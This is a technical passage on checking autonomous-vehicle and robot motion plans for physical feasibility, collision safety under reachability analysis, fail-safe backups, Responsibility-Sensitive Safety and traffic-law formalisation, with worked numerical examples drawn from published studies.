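A plan can keep the whole footprint on the road and still demand something no car can do, such as a turn sharper than the front wheels allow or a jump in speed that the engine cannot deliver. Feasibility is the property that the machine can carry out the trajectory. A program can only test this on a model of the machine, so Pek and colleagues define feasibility relative to one. Let the model be ẋ = f(x, u), which gives the rate of change of the state x (position, heading and speed) under the control input u. Let X be the set of permitted states and U the set of permitted inputs. A trajectory x(t) is feasible if

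some input u(t) ∈ U satisfies ẋ(t) = f(x(t), u(t)), with x(t) ∈ X, at every time t in the plan.

For a car, the inputs are usually acceleration and steering. Most learned planners output only poses, so the checker has to work out whether any possible inputs would produce those poses.

### The bicycle model

The usual model for this job is the kinematic bicycle model, the simplified two-wheeled car that NAVSIM also uses. Let (p, q) be the position of the rear wheel, θ the heading, v the speed, δ the steering angle of the front wheel and L the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. Then

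ṗ = v cos θ
q̇ = v sin θ
θ̇ = (v / L) tan δ
v̇ = a

In the first two equations, the rear wheel moves only in the direction the car points, so the model cannot slide sideways. The third equation gives the rate of turning. Dividing that rate by the speed gives the curvature of the path, κ = tan δ / L, which is one divided by the radius of the turn. The largest steering angle therefore sets the sharpest turn the car can make.

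The dataset paper *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) calculates a real car's steering and turning limits from the turning circle at its outer front wheel. The equivalent bicycle model has a maximum steering angle of 33.83 degrees and a minimum turning radius of 4.79 metres. The driving simulator *Waymax* (2023) uses a curvature limit of 0.3 per metre, chosen by fitting recorded drives. That corresponds to a radius of 3.3 metres, so the simulator's check would pass a turn with a 4-metre radius, which the real car cannot make.

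### Recovering the inputs from the poses

A car has a wheelbase of 3 metres, and its plan gives a pose every half second. In each of the first two steps, the car travels 5 metres and turns by 0.25 radians, or about 14 degrees. Its speed is 5 / 0.5 = 10 metres per second and its curvature is 0.25 / 5 = 0.05 per metre, a radius of 20 metres. The steering angle is arctan(3 × 0.05), or about 8.5 degrees, well within the steering limit. In the third step, the car travels 7.5 metres, so its average speed rises to 15 metres per second, which requires an acceleration of about 10 m/s². *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (Polack, Altché and colleagues, 2018) limits the planner's acceleration to 6 m/s², and under that limit the plan fails at the third step.

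When a plan gives positions without headings, *Self-Supervised Path Planning in Unstructured Environments via Global-Guided Differentiable Hard Constraint Projection* (2026) calculates the curvature from the circle through three consecutive waypoints. If a network also outputs headings, they can contradict the positions. For example, if the positions advance due east while every heading points north-east, the car would have to move sideways as well as forward, which it can't do at any steering angle.

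The toolbox of Pek and colleagues checks each pair of consecutive states by searching for the constant input that brings the model from the first state closest to the second. It accepts the step if the remaining error is below a threshold. One submitted plan for a junction looked reasonable on the map, but the check showed that the car could reach the fourth state only by exceeding its maximum acceleration. The toolbox returned the feasible part of the plan so that the developer could find the fault.

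This procedure is not quite sound, because each step starts again from the planned state, so the check ignores small errors that would accumulate on the road. The published tests used a threshold of 2 centimetres, so 20 steps that all erred by that amount in the same direction would put the car 40 centimetres off its plan. The procedure can also reject a plan that the car could follow, because the search might miss an input that works.

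Noise in the poses causes more trouble. Calculating acceleration involves taking differences between positions twice, which magnifies small errors. If the poses are a tenth of a second apart and one is 5 centimetres too far forward, the calculated acceleration is off by 10 m/s². Noise of this kind probably explains why *TPK* (Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues, 2025) found physically infeasible trajectories even in a dataset of recorded traffic. Jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, is even more sensitive to noise. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that, in one type of scenario, 98.3% of the training trajectories but only 76.6% of the generated ones stayed within the limit on sideways jerk. The paper attributes the drop partly to small speed errors that grow in the calculation. Smoothing the poses first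 reduces false alarms, but it can also hide a real violation.

A developer can avoid the reconstruction by having the network output the inputs directly. *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that forecasts other vehicles' motion in this way. It outputs bounded accelerations and a path between the road's edges, and a final layer that limits curvature turns them into a trajectory. This eliminated infeasible trajectories but slightly reduced accuracy on the usual measures. The trajectories are always feasible under the layer's own model of vehicle motion, but that model may not match the real car.

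### Friction, which the map does not record

The bicycle model has no tyres that can slip. Suppose a car is already travelling at 15 metres per second when it enters the bend of radius 20 metres. The steering angle is still 8.5 degrees, so the steering check passes. But a car on a curve of radius R needs a sideways acceleration of

v² / R = 15² / 20 = 11.25 m/s².

The tyres can supply a sideways acceleration of at most μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is 9.81 m/s². If μ is 0.8, a reasonable value for dry asphalt, the limit is about 7.8 m/s², and the car slides off the bend if it needs more than this to follow it. For a bend of radius R = 20 m, the highest possible speed is √(μgR) = √(0.8 × 9.81 × 20), or about 12.5 m/s.

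If rain lowers μ to 0.5, the limit drops to 4.9 m/s² and the highest speed to 9.9 m/s. A plan to take the bend at 12 m/s, which was feasible on the dry road, is now infeasible, although the trajectory, map and car are the same. A map of lanes and speed limits contains no friction coefficient, and one measured last week would no longer hold after rain. The checker therefore has to assume a value or get an estimate from the vehicle. Assuming a low value keeps the check sound but makes the car slow in dry weather.

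The bicycle model becomes unreliable well before the tyres let go. Polack and colleagues compared it with a more detailed simulated car on curves of constant radius. In the bicycle model, the steering angle for a given curve is the same at every speed, while the detailed car needs a different angle as the speed rises. They concluded that the simple model is valid only up to a sideways acceleration of half of μg. For the 20-metre bend, this gives:

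| | Dry road (μ = 0.8) | Wet road (μ = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bicycle model reliable up to | 8.9 m/s (32 km/h) | 7.0 m/s (25 km/h) |
| Tyres slide above | 12.5 m/s (45 km/h) | 9.9 m/s (36 km/h) |

Between the two speeds, the bend may be drivable, but a checker that uses only the bicycle model should return "undecided".

Braking uses the same grip as turning, so the total acceleration must satisfy √(a_long² + a_lat²) ≤ μg, a condition known as the friction circle. At 12 metres per second in the dry, the bend takes 7.2 of the available 7.8 m/s², which leaves 3.1 m/s² for braking. A checker that compared each acceleration with 7.8 separately would pass a plan to brake at 6 m/s² in that bend, although the combined demand is 9.4 m/s².

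*FeaXDrive* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines steering and grip in one test for learned planners. The path's curvature must stay within both a steering limit of 0.166 per metre and a grip limit of 6 m/s² divided by the speed squared. The steering limit comes from the 6-metre turning radius of the car that collected NAVSIM's data. It is the stricter limit below 6 metres per second, and the grip limit is stricter above that speed. Allowing a fixed 6 m/s² of sideways acceleration assumes a friction coefficient of at least 0.61, so the test would pass the 20-metre bend at 10.5 metres per second on the wet road, even though the car would slide.

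### From the simple model to the real car

Even on a dry road at moderate speed, no model matches a car exactly. Schürmann, Heß and colleagues, in *Ensuring Drivability of Planned Motions Using Formal Methods*, treat the real car as a simple model plus a bounded error:

ẋ ∈ { f(x, u, w) : w ∈ W }.

Here w is an error in steering and acceleration, and W is the range of errors that the check allows for. Another range covers errors in the measured position, heading and speed. With these ranges, the model predicts a set of possible motions, and the reliability of the check depends on how accurate the ranges are.

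Schürmann and colleagues set the simple model's error ranges by conformance testing. They recorded the commands sent to a car and its measured motion, then used a solver to search for errors within the ranges that would make the model reproduce each recording. If there were none, they widened the ranges and searched again, until the model could reproduce every recording.

The recordings came from five lane changes by a real automated car at 10 metres per second and from 480 simulated drives. The simulations used a model with 29 state variables and included double lane changes and slaloms at up to 25 metres per second. To cover the real drives, the ranges had to allow for errors of half a degree in steering, 0.03 m/s² in acceleration, 2.5 centimetres in each position coordinate and 0.3 degrees in heading. The simulations needed a larger allowance for acceleration error, 0.1 m/s², and their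 steering errors grew with speed.

Once the ranges are fixed, the software can compute a tube around a plan. Like the boxes of Nath and colleagues, the tube contains every state the car could be in while following the plan. Computing tubes on the road would be too slow, so Schürmann and colleagues computed them in advance for a library of two-second manoeuvres, each with its own controller. The car may start a manoeuvre up to 20 centimetres off in each direction, 1.15 degrees off in heading and 0.2 metres per second off in speed. The controller must bring it back within the same tolerances by the end, so any manoeuvre can follow any other. On the road, the planner uses a simple model that treats the car as a point. The software then replaces the plan with the closest chain of manoeuvres, looks up their tubes and checks that the car's footprint stays in free space for every state in them.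 In a numerical example, the software assembled a double lane change this way.

Tubes use up a lot of room. If the front bumper is 3.8 metres ahead of the rear axle, a heading error of 1.15 degrees moves the front corner sideways by about 8 centimetres. Adding the 20-centimetre position error gives 28 centimetres. The car in the first street example had 30 centimetres between its side and the kerb, so it would pass with 2 centimetres to spare.

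The proof covers all errors within the ranges, and those ranges come from tests. All five real drives used the same gentle manoeuvre at the same speed, with a sideways acceleration of about 2 m/s², and the simulations went no higher than 4 m/s². But the manoeuvre library allows a total acceleration of up to 10 m/s², which requires a friction coefficient slightly above 1. A wet road or worn tyres could produce errors outside the ranges, and the checker would not detect that the guarantee no longer held.

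### Scoring the path that the controller drove

Many benchmarks hand a plan's poses to a tracking controller and score where the simulated car ends up, so they never fail a plan for being infeasible. NAVSIM works this way, as *FPD-Drive* (2026) describes, and so does nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded driving. According to *Closing the Loop* (2025), nuPlan's setup prevents the simulated car from following a physically infeasible trajectory.

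Checking the simulated car's path against the map can hide an impossible plan. Suppose a plan includes a right-angle turn with a radius of 4 metres, but the simulated car can turn no tighter than 6 metres. If the car starts turning at the planned point, it comes out of the bend 2 metres too wide. It passes the check at a large junction, where it is still on the road, but fails in a narrow street, where it mounts the far kerb. Neither result shows that the car could not follow the plan.

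The *FeaXDrive* experiments suggest that planners that score well on NAVSIM often produce plans that curve too sharply for the vehicle to follow. Wang and colleagues applied their curvature test to the raw plans of two existing planners, DiffusionDrive and ReCogDrive, both of which have a perfect NAVSIM comfort score. 8.59% of DiffusionDrive's plans and 8.05% of ReCogDrive's failed. Further training to raise ReCogDrive's NAVSIM score increased its failure rate to 15.5%. In their own planner, a training penalty on excess curvature cut the failure rate from 7.51% to 0.13%, while the NAVSIM score rose only from 86.56 to 86.57 out of 100.

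Some of these failures would not matter on the road. In the team's baseline planner, 826 of the 1,380 violations occurred below 2 metres per second, where the poses are so close together that a small wobble looks like a sharp turn. The other 554 occurred at higher speeds and are harder to dismiss as wobble. The 6-metre limit may also be too strict, because if the manufacturer measured it at the outer front wheel, the equivalent bicycle model can turn more tightly.

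A tracking controller can also follow a good plan poorly. *CaRL* (2025), which trains planners by trial and error in simulation, includes a test that feeds recorded human drives through nuPlan's controller. The drives scored 93.5 out of 100, compared with 96.2 with a more accurate controller and 96.4 when the simulation placed the car exactly on the recorded path. The standard controller therefore lowered their score by almost three points, more than the one-point lead of the best learned planner over the best rule-based one in the comparison.

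In Bench2Drive, a benchmark of simulated routes, the path driven can depend very little on the plan. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that the benchmark's default controller often ignores the planner's waypoints and steers towards the next point on the route. In some scenarios it does this in more than half of all frames. When they disabled this behaviour on a ten-route subset, the driving score of one well-known planner, UniAD, fell from 53.42 to 19.76, and it completed no route successfully. The score of another, VAD, hardly changed. A dummy program that ignored all sensors and steered towards the route points at constant speed had scored 48.57 with the default controller. Two planners on ten routes are a small sample, but their results differ too much for a single fixed correction to work for other published scores.

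In *Beyond Planning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that tracking controllers on real vehicles assume a smooth, feasible plan and a known vehicle, but learned planners produce jumps in speed and plans that change from one moment to the next. They trained a network through a model of the car that includes delays and rate limits in the steering, throttle and brakes, which nearly halved the average jerk in simulation. An evaluator can more simply run the feasibility check on the raw poses and report the result beside the score for the tracked path.

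### Arms and legged robots

For a robot arm, a program first checks each joint's angle and speed against their limits. It can get both almost directly from the planned joint angles and their times. Checking the torque, the turning force that a motor must supply, takes more calculation. The program computes each joint's acceleration, then uses the masses and lengths of the links to calculate the torque needed to produce the motion against gravity.

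Suppose a single joint lifts a light rod half a metre long with a 2-kilogram load at its end. Holding the rod level takes 2 × 9.81 × 0.5, or about 9.8 newton metres. Accelerating it upwards at 8 radians per second squared takes another 2 × 0.5² × 8 = 4, for a total of 13.8. A motor with a limit of 15 newton metres can do this. With a 3-kilogram load, the same movement takes 20.7 newton metres, which exceeds the motor's limit, so the plan fails. As with friction for the car, the result depends on the weight of the load, which no model of the room includes.

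A legged robot also has to keep its balance. Its feet can push on the ground but cannot pull on it, so the ground's support must act inside the support polygon, the area enclosed by the feet touching the floor. When the robot stands still, this point is directly below its centre of mass. When it moves forwards with acceleration a and its centre of mass stays at a constant height h, the point moves backwards by ha/g. For a robot with its centre of mass 0.8 metres up, an acceleration of 2 m/s² moves the point back by 16 centimetres. If its feet reach only 10 centimetres behind the centre of mass, the robot tips over at that acceleration and can accelerate at no more than about 1.2 m/s². The feet also need enough friction to supply the horizontal force, so a wet floor can make a walking plan infeasible too.

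## Checking safety when others move unpredictably

A plan that the car can follow through free space may still end in a crash with another road user. To check for collisions, a program needs the positions of other road users at every moment of the plan. These can't be known in advance, so the program has to assume how each road user will move. The narrowest assumption is a single predicted movement for each one, and the widest is every movement that physics allows. A wider assumption protects against more possible movements, but fewer plans pass the check.

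### One predicted future

Many planners consider only the most likely movement of each road user when avoiding collisions. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, points out that such a plan is safe only if everyone moves as predicted.

Suppose two cars drive one behind the other at 20 metres per second with 8 metres between them. The rear car plans to follow the front car for four seconds. If the front car is predicted to keep its speed, this plan passes the collision test with 8 metres to spare throughout. Then the front car brakes at 8 m/s², and half a second later the rear car brakes equally hard. The front car is by then 4 metres per second slower, and it stays that much slower while both cars brake, so the rear car hits it about 2.25 seconds after the braking began. The collision test missed this because the prediction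 was wrong, not because of an error in its geometry.

A common warning measure, time to collision, has the same weakness. It is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary queue 40 metres ahead has a time to collision of two seconds. The two cars in the example have a closing speed of zero, so their time to collision is infinite until the front car brakes, even though the gap is already too short.

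Testing the plan against a thousand simulated futures is better, but what actually happens may not be among them. Althoff and Dolan, in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, note that even when only the extreme values of each uncertain quantity are tried, each added quantity doubles the number of simulations. Fifteen quantities require 32,768 simulations, and these still leave out a driver who brakes and then accelerates.

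### Everything another road user could do

Reachability analysis avoids the list by computing with sets. Let X₀ be the set of states that a road user might be in now, given the errors of the sensors, and let U be the set of steering and acceleration inputs available to it. The reachable set at time t is

R(t) = { x(t) : x(0) ∈ X₀ and u(s) ∈ U for all s from 0 to t },

where x(t) is the state that the motion model gives for the starting state x(0) and the inputs u. Adding the road user's body to every position in R(t) gives its occupancy set O(t), the ground it might cover at that time. A plan is collision-free if the car's own footprint never overlaps any road user's occupancy set.

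For example, a car 4.5 metres long might be driving at 10 metres per second. The sensors locate its front bumper to within half a metre, and the car can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 4 m/s². After one second, the bumper has moved 6 metres if the driver brakes as hard as possible and 12 metres if the driver accelerates as hard as possible. Allowing for the sensor error, the bumper is between 5.5 and 12.5 metres ahead of its measured starting position, so some part of the car could be anywhere from 1 to 12.5 metres ahead of that position. After two seconds, the bumper has moved 28 metres if the car accelerated, or 6.25 metres if it braked to a stop. The stretch the car could occupy has grown from 11.5 metres to more than 27.

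*Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) also gives every uncertain quantity an upper and lower bound and checks safety step by step. For realistic models, programs usually compute a larger set that contains the exact one, which keeps the check sound.

The car being checked needs a reachable set too, like the tubes of Schürmann and colleagues. Althoff and Dolan explain why a fixed safety margin is a poor substitute. The car can be more than a metre off its plan in a fast evasive manoeuvre, but a margin that large would stop it from driving slowly between two parked cars, where its error is much smaller.

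Sideways movement causes the most trouble. After t seconds, a road user that can accelerate at up to 8 m/s² in any direction can be anywhere within ½ × 8 × t² metres of where it would be at constant velocity, which is 4 metres after one second, 16 after two and 36 after three. A real car can't slide sideways, so the area it can reach is smaller, but it grows in much the same way. On a street with lanes 3.5 metres wide, two oncoming cars 1.8 metres wide pass with 1.7 metres between them, and under this model one of them could cross that gap in 0.65 seconds. Every plan to pass an oncoming car therefore fails the check, and so does stopping, because the other car could still drive into the stationary one.

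Pek, Koschi and Althoff report that over long horizons the sets can block the whole drivable area. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that a car with traffic on all sides can do nothing to prevent the other vehicles from hitting it, and that the only way to avoid such situations is to stay in the car park.

Researchers have since made the sets faster to compute and more specific. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) computes a full reachable set for every candidate plan while the vehicle is moving. *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) computes sets that depend on the direction of travel and updates them as the vehicles move. But even a fast check will still reject the plan to pass an oncoming car if it allows for every physically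 possible swerve.

### Lawful behaviour and legal safety

Althoff and Dolan settle for a weaker guarantee, legal safety, which means that the car never causes a collision. They make four assumptions:

1. The sensors detect every relevant road user.
2. The motion models include all the behaviour that matters for not causing a crash.
3. The bounds on errors and disturbances are wide enough. If they hold only with some probability, such as 99.999%, then so does the guarantee.
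4. Other road users obey traffic rules until the car observes them breaking one.

The fourth assumption keeps the sets small. Pek, Koschi and Althoff apply three rules to other vehicles: they don't drive backwards in a lane, they stop accelerating at a given speed, and they change lanes only into a lane with the same direction of travel. The lane rule removes the oncoming car's swerve from its occupancy set, so the plan to pass it succeeds. If a driver does cross the line, the program drops that rule for that driver and computes the larger set. The speed rule can also be loosened. In later tests, Pek and Althoff used a "speeding factor" of 1.2 to allow for drivers who exceed the limit by a fifth.

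People break traffic laws, and dropping a rule after someone breaks it may be too late. An oncoming driver who drifts across the line 0.65 seconds before the cars meet leaves almost no time to react. Several academics raised this problem in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm* when Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff published a study of the method in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. Ron Chrisley of the University of Sussex wrote that it would be little comfort to a victim's family that the car had not strictly caused the crash, if it could have avoided the crash by expecting predictable but illegal behaviour.

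The researchers reply that the program can drop a rule before anyone breaks it. In one of their scenarios, a pedestrian walks along the pavement looking at his phone and then steps into the road. Pek (2020) reports in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* that the team removed the rule against crossing for this pedestrian in advance, and the car slowed down in time. Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield objected that a car's sensors cannot tell that someone is looking at a phone. Pek suggests that a separate prediction program could decide when to drop a rule, but in this scenario the researchers decided. The result therefore shows that the car can avoid a careless pedestrian once he has been identified as careless, but identifying him may be harder.

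No choice of rules removes this problem entirely, because a checker that allowed for every illegal movement would again produce sets that block the road.

### A plan with a verified way out

Even if other road users obey the law, the set of positions each could reach grows with time, so a complete ten-second plan will often overlap one of these sets. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff therefore check only the beginning of a plan and the fail-safe trajectory that follows it, a backup manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe state whatever the others lawfully do.

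Suppose an autonomous vehicle's planner proposes to continue at 10 metres per second although a stationary car blocks the lane 40 metres ahead. With a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 3 + 12.5 = 15.5 metres to stop. It can follow the bad plan for 24.5 metres, or 2.45 seconds, and still stop in time. Pek and Althoff call this limit the time-to-react. The first 2.45 seconds of the plan pass the check if a braking manoeuvre follows them, even though the full plan ends in a crash. If the planner produces a new plan every 0.6 seconds, it has several chances to replace the bad plan before the vehicle has to brake.

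The backup has to end in a state that is safe indefinitely, or it would only postpone the danger. Pek and Althoff define such states recursively, so that a state is safe if a collision-free trajectory leads from it to another safe state. They call the set of these states the invariably safe set. The exact set is hard to compute, so their program uses two sufficient conditions. A state belongs to the set if the car is far enough behind the vehicle ahead to brake, or far enough behind to swerve into the next lane.

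A car can still swerve around an obstacle when it is too late to brake. At 12.5 metres per second, the car needs about 23 metres to brake at 4 m/s² for a stationary obstacle, but only 15 metres to move over by one lane at a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s². That swerve needs slightly more grip than dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.8 provides. The highest sideways acceleration the researchers measured in their test drives was 4.8 m/s², at which the swerve needs about 19 metres.

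Fail-safe trajectories allow a proof by induction that the car is always safe. The claim is that in every planning cycle the car is following a trajectory that has passed the check and ends in an invariably safe state.

*Start.* The car is standing still in a permitted place, and its backup is to stay there.

For the induction step, suppose the claim is true in cycle k. The program tests a new plan joined to a new backup. If they pass before the car has to commit, the car switches to them. If they fail, or the computation takes too long, the car continues on its previous trajectory, including the backup at its end. That trajectory is still safe because the earlier check covered everything the others could lawfully do during that time. Either way, the claim is true in cycle k + 1.

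The checker can therefore treat an undecided verdict as a fail without leaving the car stranded. Pek, Koschi and Althoff also store the last verified backup plan in redundant memory, so the car can follow it if the checker breaks down.

The proof also depends on the car following its backup closely. In one test drive, the car was up to 2.25 metres off its planned position along the road, and in another it was up to 0.96 metres off sideways. The test car was 2.17 metres wide, so in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane it had 0.67 metres on each side. Pek and Althoff leave tracking error outside the scope of their work, but suggest enlarging the obstacles by a safety margin or computing the car's own reachable set.

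### Trials on a test track and in recorded traffic

The researchers tested the method on a real car and on recorded traffic. Over two days in August 2018, a BMW 7 Series made 127 test drives without a collision on a fenced site near Munich, in weather from heavy rain to sunshine. The stationary obstacles were a foam car and a foam pedestrian, and the moving road users were simulated. Some drives used a deliberately bad planner that picked random speeds and weaved from side to side. In one, this planner accelerated the BMW towards the foam car, and the backup stopped it directly in front of the obstacle. In the examples Pek describes, each check took 13 to 27 milliseconds.

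The team tested the method in denser traffic by running it on three scenes they had recorded in the Munich area. The car replanned every 600 milliseconds, and the check took 177 milliseconds on average on a laptop processor. Predicting the other road users took 29 milliseconds, finding the area the car could safely reach took 92, and planning the backup took 56.

The scenes were a left turn at a junction, a lane change in heavy traffic and the pedestrian with the phone. In the left turn, the check rejected the plan while a cyclist approached, and the backup stopped the car before the junction. Once the cyclist passed, the check accepted a turn ahead of the oncoming traffic. In the lane change, the first backup was to swerve back into the old lane, but the car never needed it.

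Pek repeated the left turn and the pedestrian scene with two other planners, one of which ignored all other road users. The car still avoided every collision. With the planner that ignored everyone, it braked at up to 6 m/s² before the junction and stopped there for less than two seconds. In the pedestrian scene, its average speed was 5% higher than with the careful planner. These results support the claim that the car's safety does not depend on the planner, but they come from only two scenes, and the recorded road users could not react to the car.

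Several of the academics expected the method to make cars too cautious. John McDermid of the University of York noted that one figure in the study showed the car on a backup path more than half the time, which could make it a nuisance or even a danger to others. Benjamin Heydecker of University College London expected slow, stop-go driving and thought the method was better suited to pedestrian plazas and roads reserved for autonomous vehicles. Althoff replied in a press release from the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2020) that the safety module did not reduce driving performance in the simulations.

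Better evidence on this point comes from four drives through afternoon traffic with a human at the wheel. Pek and Althoff checked afterwards how often their method would have intervened. They report the drive with the most interventions, in which 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%) failed. They then examined each failure by hand, and their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Cause of the failed check | Justified? | Checks |
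| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | Yes | 26 |
| Large uncertainty about the surroundings | Yes | 18 |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | Yes | 3 |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | No | 33 |
| Optimisation software found no backup | No | 14 |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped area | No | 7 |

The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. That is a modest disruption, and better software could remove the causes of most of the unjustified failures. But the human driver had the right of way on most of the route and kept control throughout. If the method had actually intervened, the drive would have gone differently from that point on.

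*SanDRA* (2025) applies the same scheme to the driving decisions of a large language model, which is harder to inspect than earlier planners. It uses the most likely movements of other vehicles to discard options that would break traffic rules, but its safety guarantee does not depend on those movements. It uses set-based predictions to mark the states that the car must not enter, and computes fail-safe solutions in parallel.

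### Road users the car cannot see

Althoff and Dolan's first assumption, that the sensors detect everyone relevant, fails whenever a lorry or a hill blocks the view. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three crashes in 2023 and 2024 in which another vehicle blocked a driverless Waymo car's view. In one, the car struck a cyclist who had been behind a delivery truck.

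A set-based check can allow for hidden road users by treating every place out of sight as possibly occupied. Suppose a car approaching the top of a hill can see only 15 metres of road. There may be a stationary car just beyond that. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², the approaching car can stop within 15 metres only if its speed v is at most about 11.3 m/s, the solution of 0.2v + v²/10 = 15. At 15 m/s it would need 25.5 metres.

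Nyberg and colleagues simulated this situation with three versions of a planner. The first considered only visible vehicles, so the car kept its speed and could not stop in time. The second added a safety check for hidden vehicles, which prevented the crash, but the car drove normally for two seconds and then braked as hard as it could, whether or not anything was there. The third took the check into account while planning, so the car slowed down early and the check never had to intervene. Much of the second version's apparent over-caution therefore came from planning without taking the check into account.

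The simulation had a single lane and assumed perfect detection of everything in view, so it did not test what happens when the perception software misses or misclassifies a visible object. McDermid cited the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, as an example of this failure and warned that a checker using the planner's sensors would probably share the planner's errors. Nyberg and colleagues suggest also treating the edge of the visible area as hidden, which would help with objects near that edge. But a pedestrian missed in the middle of the view would still be absent from the occupancy sets, so the check would pass a plan that drives through that spot.

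### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a simpler check. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into formulas. It has five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, give way to a driver who fails to yield, even when you have priority, be careful where visibility is poor, and prevent any crash you can without causing another.

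The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum following distance. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars and ρ the response time of the rear car. In the worst case, the front car brakes at b_max, while the rear car accelerates at a during its response time and then brakes at only b_min. The safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max),

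or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

For the two cars at 20 metres per second, let ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². During the response time the rear car covers 10 + 0.375 ≈ 10.4 metres and speeds up to 21.5 metres per second. It then needs 21.5² / 8 ≈ 57.8 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 400 / 16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres, far more than the 8-metre gap that passed the collision test.

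If the gap falls below the safe distance, for instance because another car cuts in, the rear car must make a "proper response". Its acceleration may not exceed a during the response time, and it must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always responds this way never hits the car ahead, provided that the car ahead stays within the assumed limits. The check also takes little computation, because the program computes a limit on acceleration for each nearby car separately and applies the strictest one.

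The result depends heavily on the braking limits:

| Changed assumption | Safe distance |
| --- | --- |
| None | 43 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 68 m |
| Rear car always brakes at 8 m/s² | 14 m |

A car that keeps 43 metres behind one that can actually brake at 10 m/s² may hit it, and the proof does not apply. Assuming that cars can stop instantly would be safer, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because it would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the limits, with different values for human drivers, automated cars and wet or icy roads, which would make the trade-off between risk and traffic flow a public decision.

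Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for relying on common-sense behaviour that other drivers may not show, and for lacking a formal specification that a program could check a trajectory against. The first criticism also applies to their own method, which relies on lawful behaviour. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly answers the second. It expresses RSS as a formal model and proves that cars following the model don't collide, using KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems. The proof also applies to Python code generated from the model, but it covers only movement along the lane.

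### Robots that stop before contact

Indoors, there are no traffic rules to help predict what people will do, and anyone can walk into a robot. Robot designers therefore often aim for passive safety, which means the robot is at rest if contact occurs. Pek, Koschi and Althoff describe planners that ensure this with braking trajectories computed in advance.

For passive safety, the clearance to the nearest person has to exceed the distance the robot travels before it stops plus the distance the person could cover in that time. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second, responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s² stops after 0.7 seconds and 0.45 metres. A person moving at up to 2 metres per second could cover 1.4 metres in that time, so the robot needs a clearance of 1.85 metres. If the robot moves at half the speed, it needs only about 1.06 metres, which is why such robots slow down near people.

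In 2013, Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer used a theorem prover to verify rules of this kind for ground robots. They proved passive safety and a stronger property, that the robot stops early enough for the other party to have room to stop too. Proofs like these usually need human guidance, so a robot can't produce a new one for each plan. Instead, engineers prove the rule once for every situation the model allows, and the robot only has to check that its clearance is large enough.

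Assumptions about movement also matter indoors. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2025) describes a low-powered robot that runs a small model checker, a program that searches through possible sequences of actions. The program plans several steps ahead in real time, but on the assumption that the surroundings stand still. Its plans are therefore not guaranteed to be safe if a person walks into the robot's path.

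Being at rest is less safe for a car than for a slow indoor robot. Harold Thimbleby of Swansea University, responding to the 2020 study, objected that a stationary car is not always safe and gave British motorways as an example. Pek's backups partly address this by restricting where the car may stop. In the left-turn scene, it had to stop before or after the junction, never inside it. But a motorway with no hard shoulder may have no good stopping place within reach, and a car that stops in its lane depends on the drivers behind to keep a safe distance, as the law requires.

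## Checking a trajectory against traffic law

Traffic laws can be hard to turn into tests. For example, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty on which many countries base their traffic codes, requires drivers to stay a "sufficient distance" behind the vehicle ahead to avoid a collision if it suddenly slows down or stops. Rizaldi (2019), in *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, points out that most formal tools cannot work with this rule until someone decides how large that distance is.

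Some rules are easier to check than others. A speed limit is already a number, and a planner can treat a red light as a wall across the lane that disappears when the light turns green. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) calls this use of imaginary obstacles the traditional approach, and notes that it does not scale to rules about how several road users interact. For example, if another car cuts in, whether a short gap is lawful depends on who created it and how long ago.

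### From legal text to a formula

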